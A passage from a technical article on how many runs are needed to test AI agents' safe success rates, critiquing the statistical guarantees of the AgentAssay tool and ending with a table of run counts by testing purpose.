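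The test assumes that every run has the same chance of a safe success, independently of the others. Drawing a new task at random for each run satisfies this assumption, and the verdict then applies to the whole population of tasks. In the 100-task example, the agent's true rate is 0.70, but if the 75 easy tasks came first, its rate would look like 0.90 and it could easily be released before being tested on a hard one.

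Developers usually run many attempts in parallel, which reduces the saving. They can check the total after every batch of, say, ten without raising the limit of 1/18 on false passes. But they should not publish the observed rate as an estimate of q, because the quickest way to release is 25 passes in a row, which gives an observed rate of 100% even if the true rate is 90%.

### AgentAssay's three verdicts

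Bhardwaj builds both kinds of test into AgentAssay. He estimates that a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, too much for a team that releases several times a day.

With a fixed number of runs, the tool calculates a 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate. The verdict is *pass* if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, *fail* if the whole interval is below it, and *inconclusive* otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an observed rate of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, but a pass after 200. An agent whose true rate is 90% has only about an 11% chance of a *pass* verdict with 50 runs, and needs about 360 runs for an 80% chance.

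Bhardwaj states a theorem that an agent below the threshold passes the test with probability at most α, here 5%. This holds easily with 50 runs and a threshold of 0.85, where passing takes at least 48 successful runs and an agent exactly at the threshold achieves that 1.4% of the time. But Wilson intervals contain the true rate only approximately 95% of the time, so the guarantee can fail in small samples. After five successes in five runs, the interval starts at 0.5655. If the threshold is 0.565, an agent just below it passes the test 5.8% of the time.

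Safety thresholds close to 1 cause a larger problem. AgentAssay also states that an agent that meets the threshold will get a fail verdict at most 5% of the time. If the threshold is 99.9% safe runs and the test has 100 runs, a single violation puts the top of the Wilson interval at 99.8%, so the verdict is fail. An agent that is safe in exactly 99.9% of runs meets the threshold, but it has at least one violation in 100 runs 9.5% of the time, so it fails more often than the stated 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval would give an inconclusive verdict after one violation. Bhardwaj uses that interval in the full proof, so the guarantee applies to Clopper–Pearson and not to the Wilson interval that the tool uses for its verdict.

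Exact guarantees require wider margins of error. Mahmud and colleagues calculated an exact margin of 7 to 8 points for the average drop in their experiment, which is more than the largest drop they observed. None of their six significant results would have remained significant with that margin, so they used approximate intervals and said so.

The rule for comparing versions declares a failure only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least δ. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule can't detect it much more than half the time, however many runs there are. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim that, with enough runs, the rule detects a true drop of δ at least 90% of the time when β is 0.10. A developer who wants to catch 10-point drops reliably should set δ well below 10 points.

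To test one run at a time, AgentAssay uses Wald's test with the roles reversed. It starts by assuming the agent is good, so α limits false alarms and β limits false passes. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, it passes an agent after 20 straight successes instead of 25, and it passes an agent with a 0.80 success rate up to about 10% of the time. Swapping the two values is better for a developer who cares more about false passes.

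Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models and three kinds of agent. A saving that large is possible when agents are far from the limits. In the earlier example, an agent that never fails would stop after 25 runs instead of 109, a saving of 77%. Wald's approximation gives a saving of about 40% for an agent at 0.90 and about 59% for one at 0.80. Bhardwaj's example for these rates gives averages of 52 and 34 runs, but his formulas give about 54 for both. A developer should therefore not expect a 78% saving on an agent that might be close to the limit.

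AgentAssay can also save runs by starting the total from the results of an earlier version, but this is risky. With the values above, 20 straight passes by the old version put the total beyond the limit for a pass, so the new version would pass without being run. Bhardwaj's bound allows the error rate to rise from 5% to about 53% in this case, although he says the loss of error control stays small with up to 20 earlier runs.

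### Run counts by purpose

The table below uses the variances from the 100-task example, with d = 3 points, a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power except where noted.

Pass^k needs the most runs of any entry. On the 100 fixed tasks, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 has a standard error of 4.3 points with 5 runs per task, 2.8 with 10 and 2.0 with 20. Reducing the standard error to 1.21 points takes 51 runs per task, compared with 7 for the safe success rate.

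If an agent's true violation rate is 0.1%, requiring 300 runs without a violation would reject it about 26% of the time. Allowing one violation in 473 runs keeps the same 1% bound, and the agent would pass 92% of the time.

| Purpose | Tasks and runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rough score for new tasks, with a standard error of 4.6 points | 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 |
| Show that an agent is above a threshold on 100 fixed tasks | 7 runs per task | 700 |
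| Show the same for the population of tasks | 1,440 tasks, 1 run each | 1,440 |
| Compare two versions on 100 fixed tasks | 13 runs per task for each version | 2,600 |
| Test pass^5 against a threshold on 100 fixed tasks | 51 runs per task | 5,100 |
| Show that violations occur in less than 1% of runs | A new task for each run, at most one violation | 473 |
| Distinguish a rate of 0.90 from 0.80 with Wald's test (10% false rejections) | A new task for each run | About 45 to 65 on average |
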